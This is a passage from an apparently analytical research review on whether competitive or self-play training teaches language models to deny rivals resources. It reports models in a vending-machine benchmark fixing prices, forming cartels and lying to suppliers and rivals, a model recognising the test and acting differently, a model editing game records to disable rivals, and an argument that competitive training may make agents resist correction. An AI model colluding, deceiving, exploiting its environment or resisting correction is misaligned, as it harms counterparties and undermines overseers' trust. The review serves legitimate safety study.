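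The link to supply control is weaker still. Anthropic says the training led to dishonesty but doesn't mention control over competitors' stock. The link rests on Andon Labs finding supply leverage among the earlier models and none in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may have lacked the means rather than the inclination, since an agent with an empty machine has little to sell to its rivals. However, Fable 5 also earned far less than Opus 4.7 and still made its plan.

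How Fable 5's behaviour bears on the cause depends on how Anthropic trained the model. If Anthropic left out the business component, that component isn't necessary for supply control. If Anthropic used a revised version of the component, the return of the behaviour would be expected if the company's explanation is right. In May, Anthropic wrote that it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping behaviour ethical.

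A model's score on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit evidently doesn't predict how it will treat competitors in a year-long contest for money. In the audit, other models investigate how it behaves in a wide range of scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published six days before the vending-machine results, calls it the company's "most aligned model to date" on this audit. Both findings can be right, because a model may behave well in most situations and badly in such a contest.

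### Is this only ordinary play?

A sceptic could answer that Andon Labs set up a game, told the agents to win it and then criticised their tactics. People don't treat bluffing in poker as evidence that a player is dishonest elsewhere. The agents had one measure of success, and no real competitor lost any money.

This objection applies best to supply control. A shopkeeper has no duty to tell the shop next door where she buys her chocolate, and plenty of real companies sell to their competitors. Deliberately giving a rival bad advice about suppliers is less respectable. Fixing prices and inventing quotes are further from normal business, but neither is control of a resource. So supply control, the behaviour most relevant to hide-and-seek, is mostly not what made the test notorious.

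But the prompt can't be the full explanation, because models given the same goal behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, refused to collude and wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Andon Labs' results also show that an agent doesn't have to cheat to do well.

| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
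| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, didn't collude |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, didn't collude |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, didn't collude |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never accepted a cartel |

The most successful model on this list was also the most honest. The balances come from games without competitors, so they can't show whether controlling a rival's supplies would have helped. But GPT-6 Sol won most of its Arena games without colluding, and Fable 5 came last in the Arena games it played.

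The sceptic's account also fits Fable 5 poorly. The model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered passing off a price agreement as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. A player who thought a game permitted any conduct would have no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates, from one evaluation, that Fable 5 avoided the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect.

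Knowing that the customers were simulated made some misconduct easier. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". But Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude on the grounds that the simulation might punish it. TechFeed reports that Petersson, replying to people who find the fictional setting reassuring, said nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

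Suspicion can also distort the test in the other direction, as it did with Claude Fable 5.2. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about how the simulation set demand. It assumed that a supplier going out of business was a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and ranked 12th playing alone. An agent that doubts whether its suppliers are real is unlikely to build a wholesale business, so a low rate of supply control in such a model would be weak evidence of what it would do in a real company.

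Changing the prompt, as Hoang did with GPT-6 Astra and chess, would be a fairer test of the sceptic's view. Andon Labs could run the same models in the same Arena but also tell them to deal fairly with competitors. If the misleading advice and conditional offers disappeared, the original instructions would explain much of that behaviour. Obedience would be a less convincing explanation if a model still tried to gain control over its rivals' stock.

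## Would competitive training teach language models to control resources?

Anthropic blamed part of Opus 4.7's behavior in the vending-machine test on a component of the model's training. A language model trained through competition, as the hiders were, would probably learn to withhold a resource if doing so won games, and it would need far less practice than they did. It is much less certain whether the model would also withhold resources outside the game, because researchers who train language models on competitive games have mostly measured how well the models reason afterwards.

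The two kinds of training differ in five ways that affect what agents learn about denial.

| Condition | Hide-and-seek | Competitive training of language models | Effect on learned denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents find strategies | Random trials, about 110 million episodes before ramp defence | They start with what people have written about sabotage and bargaining | Much more likely |
| What earns reward | Keeping the hiders hidden, or finding them | Usually winning | Similar in zero-sum games, less likely in others |
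| Whether opponents adapt | Always | In self-play, though some runs use a fixed opponent | More likely with self-play, if training stays stable |
| What agents can withhold | Ramps and boxes | Often only a square on a board, or information | Less likely |
| What pulls against winning | A penalty for straying | Often earlier training as an assistant, or a penalty for drifting from the starting model | Less likely |

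A designer could easily change the fourth condition by writing a game in which players can lock a supply of resources. The other conditions are harder to judge without looking at the results of competitive training so far.

### Starting with the idea of denial

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play for 400 steps with 128 samples per step, or 51,200 samples in total. The hiders needed about 2,000 times as many episodes before they began to lock ramps away, so a model that had to discover resource denial by chance at the hiders' rate would almost certainly never do so in a run of this length. But if the model already tried to cut off its opponent's supplies in one game in a hundred, the run would contain about 500 examples for the algorithm to reinforce.

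The opponent also starts with some knowledge. It may be able to use a tool in its first game, so taking the tool away may be an advantage from the beginning.

Some models rarely use underhanded tactics, however. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested three older models on a guessing game without training them, and none deceived its opponent when only winning or losing was at stake. When the prompt threatened a shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived its opponent in 27 percent of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42 percent, while GPT-4o never did. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models sharing a network's capacity tended to cooperate when the prompt described many rounds and a game that wasn't zero-sum. If models like these were trained on a similar prompt, they might be unlikely to start denying each other resources.

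### What self-play has taught so far

Liu and colleagues used three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a negotiation over resources. One model played both seats and received a reward only at the end of each game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The algorithm subtracted a running average of past returns for each game and seat, since moving first can be an advantage. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only their moves.

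In tic-tac-toe, a player can deny the opponent a winning square by taking it first. Poker has no comparable move. In the negotiation game, scoring the result as a contest changes which trades are worth making. Suppose a trade would add 2 points to a player's holdings and 5 to the opponent's. A player who cares only about her own holdings would accept, but one who has to finish ahead would refuse. A model could therefore learn from wins and losses to hold on to something mainly because its opponent needs it. Liu and colleagues don't report in their main results how often their models did this.

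They did measure reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent, although the model had trained on no mathematics problems. Imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7 percent. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions.

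Skills learned in a game therefore carry over much better in these models than they did in the hide-and-seek agents, which couldn't use their shelter-building skills to enclose a cylinder. That makes it more plausible that resource denial would carry over too, but a model could learn the reasoning behind denial without becoming inclined to practice it. A model that has learned to work out what an opponent stands to lose could use that skill to hurt a rival or to find a fair trade.

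*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) extended the method to 29 families of zero-sum games, most of them written by a language model. Fixed code handles the rewards and hidden information, and a second model rewrites each game from its description to check that both versions behave alike. These checks should catch many of the kind of faults that the hide-and-seek agents exploited. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's games raised its score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5 percent, and self-play then added 2.4 points. Competition accounted for a small part of the gain, and the reported tests again covered reasoning and play, not conduct towards others.

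*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came a little closer to measuring conduct by also training models on Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. The trained models then answered exam questions in teams. Models trained on competitive games did best in a team that debated, and the model trained on Hanabi did best in a team that cooperated. The kind of game evidently affected how well a model worked with others, but the score was the share of correct answers, so a model that bullied its teammates into the right answer would still have scored well.

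### What models learn from winning by talk

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's conduct outside the game. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, including Werewolves, in which villagers try to identify and vote out the werewolves among them. The model first imitated winning play and then learned from wins and losses. In the main run, it controlled one player, frozen copies of it played its teammates, and a fixed, stronger model played the opposing team. Its win rate rose from 57 to 81 percent.

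Voting a player out incapacitates them, but the rules require it. Agents can also withhold information, and here training affected the two sides differently. Villagers who could inspect other players reported their findings in 63 percent of cases, up from 35 percent. Hidden players accused people they knew to be innocent in 34 percent of their speeches, up from 22 percent, and told fewer outright falsehoods, which are easier to disprove than accusations.

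The same shift appeared in a separate test, where the model acted as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news. Between the imitation stage and the end of a longer run, outright lies fell from 47 to 31 percent of conversations, while partial lies, such as evasions, rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful answers didn't change significantly. Rewarding the model for winning therefore changed how it deceived people outside the games, but not clearly how often. This is the best evidence so far that competitive habits can carry over to other settings, but it concerns lying, and the games had no tools or supplies to take.

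Competition can make language models less honest even when they have no way to interfere with each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer to a competing version. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. El and Zou tested the models only on the tasks used in training, so the study doesn't show whether they became less honest elsewhere.

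He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one policy controlling both teams. It did as well as the main method for 40 updates, then broke down near the ninetieth, when the model began to write without stopping. In two-player games, however, Liu and colleagues got worse results from fixed opponents than from self-play. A model trained against Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. A long sequence of strategies and counter-strategies needs opponents that keep adapting, so unstable self-play would make a sequence like the hiders' less likely.

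### Language models that write strategies for Gathering and Cleanup

A language model can also write a strategy as a program. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to do this for two games, Gathering and Cleanup. In Gathering, agents pick apples and can tag rivals out. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. An agent loses 1 point for clearing waste or for firing a penalty beam, which takes 50 points from the agent it hits and removes that agent for 25 steps.

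Ten agents ran the same program for 1,000 steps. The model then revised the program three times, each time given the current version and its average reward. In a second condition, it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with short definitions, but was still told to maximise reward. The table gives the total apples collected per step by all ten agents, minus any deductions.

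| Game and model | First program | Revised after seeing reward only | Revised after seeing the social measures too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

A representative Gathering program from the reward-only condition divided the field into strips but chased wounded rivals and fired at any that came close. A program from the other condition assigned each agent the apples nearest to it and never fired.

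The fighting in the first program can't have come from the reward. Every rival was a copy running the same code, and the score was the average over all of them, so removing one could only shift apples between copies. The field had about 120 places where an apple grew back after 25 steps, so it could produce at most 4.8 apples per step, and Gemini's programs already collected nearly that many. The idea of fighting came from the model's prior knowledge or from the prompt, which described the beam and included a function called "exploitative_action", and it persisted through three rounds of feedback on reward.

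The program may also be peaceful partly because the model had been told that a higher peace score meant less aggression. Gallego doesn't report the peace scores, so the two programs show what can happen but not how often.

In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of cheating at Cleanup. One of its programs used an exploit to incapacitate rivals, editing the game's records so that they stayed out forever. This raised the cheater's reward from 17 to 103 against rivals that only picked apples. It gained nothing against rivals that cleaned the river (103 instead of 104), because removing them left the cheater alone with the waste. An agent that learns from outcomes therefore has a reason to leave rivals in play when they do useful work.

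Gallego's models had fixed parameters throughout, so they were not trained as the hiders were. The results do suggest that competitive training would start with a model that proposes attacks in its early attempts, before any reward has favoured them.

### Anderson's argument about training agents together

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argued in August 2026 that different ways of training agents together carry different dangers. Agents trained only to cooperate may become too willing to abandon their own tasks for a group's. If several agents share a task and each is rewarded for its apparent contribution, they may learn to claim credit, or to obscure their work so that others can't take credit for it. Direct competition may reward conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain influence over other agents. Anderson adds that agents trained to resist exploitation may also hold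 on to their goals more firmly when people try to correct them.

Obscuring work so that colleagues can't build on it is resource denial, and an agent's incentive to do it depends on how it is rewarded. Suppose one of three agents writes a tool that would add 2 points to each colleague's contribution. Sharing the tool raises that agent's reward by 4 points if all three are rewarded for the team's total, but lowers it by 2 if each is rewarded for its own contribution minus the average of the other two.

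Developers could create this incentive without meaning to. The algorithm that He and colleagues used has the model play the same starting position eight times and scores each attempt against the average of the eight. This is harmless if the attempts run separately, but if they shared a computer, an attempt that broke the others' tools would lower the average and so improve its own relative score.

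Anderson's reasoning about competition is stronger than his evidence, which consists mainly of Anthropic's account of the component it removed from Opus 4.8's training and the turf war, in which models fought without any known training for such a conflict. He also doubts that having a second model grade agents for bad behaviour would solve the problem, because agents that still gain from the behaviour may learn to hide it.

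Developers have reasons to train agents together anyway. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts to coordinate agents. According to Anderson, public information so far shows developers training only subagents, which take orders from a coordinating agent. Leaving out adversarial training may also have drawbacks beyond Opus 4.8's losses to scammers. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, suggests that removing this training probably explains why the model got somewhat worse at resisting instructions planted in the material it reads.

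### Can a model keep hard play inside games?

A language model could learn to compete hard in games but not elsewhere, because its prompt can say that it is playing a game. The hiders had no such information and acted only in the arena.

Some evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a method in which training prompts request an unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't adopt it generally. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used it on models learning from flawed examples, such as code written to pass only the tests provided. When the prompts explicitly requested such code, the models picked up less of the habit and learned the intended skills almost as well. The method worked in all four settings the researchers tried.

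A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), proposes an explanation. If the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The rules of a game might have the same effect. A model whose instructions say that players may cut off each other's supplies could learn to do so only when the rules allow it.

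This protection can fail under prompts that standard tests don't cover. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil. Training on insecure code usually makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations too, and the prompt reduces this on standard tests. But the models still misbehaved under several other prompts that mentioned neither malice nor insecure code. By analogy, a model that seems to play hard only in games might also do so in a price negotiation, which resembles a game because it has rivals, offers and a score in dollars.

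Neither side of this argument has tested resource denial. The inoculation studies trained models on examples of bad behaviour rather than through competition. In He and colleagues' assistant test, behaviour learned in the games carried over, at least for deception.

### What a controlled test would need

An experimenter could train several copies of one model on a game in which two players each need a shared tool to finish a job. Either player can lock the tool, but locking it takes time.

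| Training | What it would help to isolate |
|---|---|
| Self-play for wins and losses, with working locks | The main case |
| The same, but locks have no effect on the opponent | The effect of competition without denial |
| The same game with working locks, but both players earn the joint total | The effect of practice with locks |
| The main case, with prompts that ask for ruthless play | Whether inoculation confines the behaviour |
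| None | What the model did to begin with |

The copy in the main case must first learn to deny resources in the game, or its behaviour elsewhere wouldn't be evidence about transfer. The experimenter would then stop training all five copies and give them ordinary work. In some tasks, a colleague would need the same files for a compatible job, so locking the colleague out would gain nothing. In others, the jobs would conflict but leave room for a bargain, as in the turf war, where copies of Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce. Only some of the tasks should resemble the training game, in case the behaviour appears only in familiar settings.

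Each test should start in a new conversation. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that models showed more antisocial traits after competitive games even without training, and more still after facing malicious opponents. If the conversation still included a transcript of the game, the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the transcript.

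Each copy would also have to complete about 430 tasks for the test to reliably distinguish a lockout rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent. The training would need repeating too, because the same recipe can give different results. After the same number of updates, one of He and colleagues' runs won 54 percent of games it hadn't trained on, while another with the same recipe won 38 percent.

Liu and colleagues trained their models on eight high-end graphics chips, so a university laboratory could run a small version of the experiment. A positive result would be informative at any model size, but a negative result from a model with four billion parameters would be weaker evidence about the largest models, because the small model might not know how to lock a colleague out of a computer.
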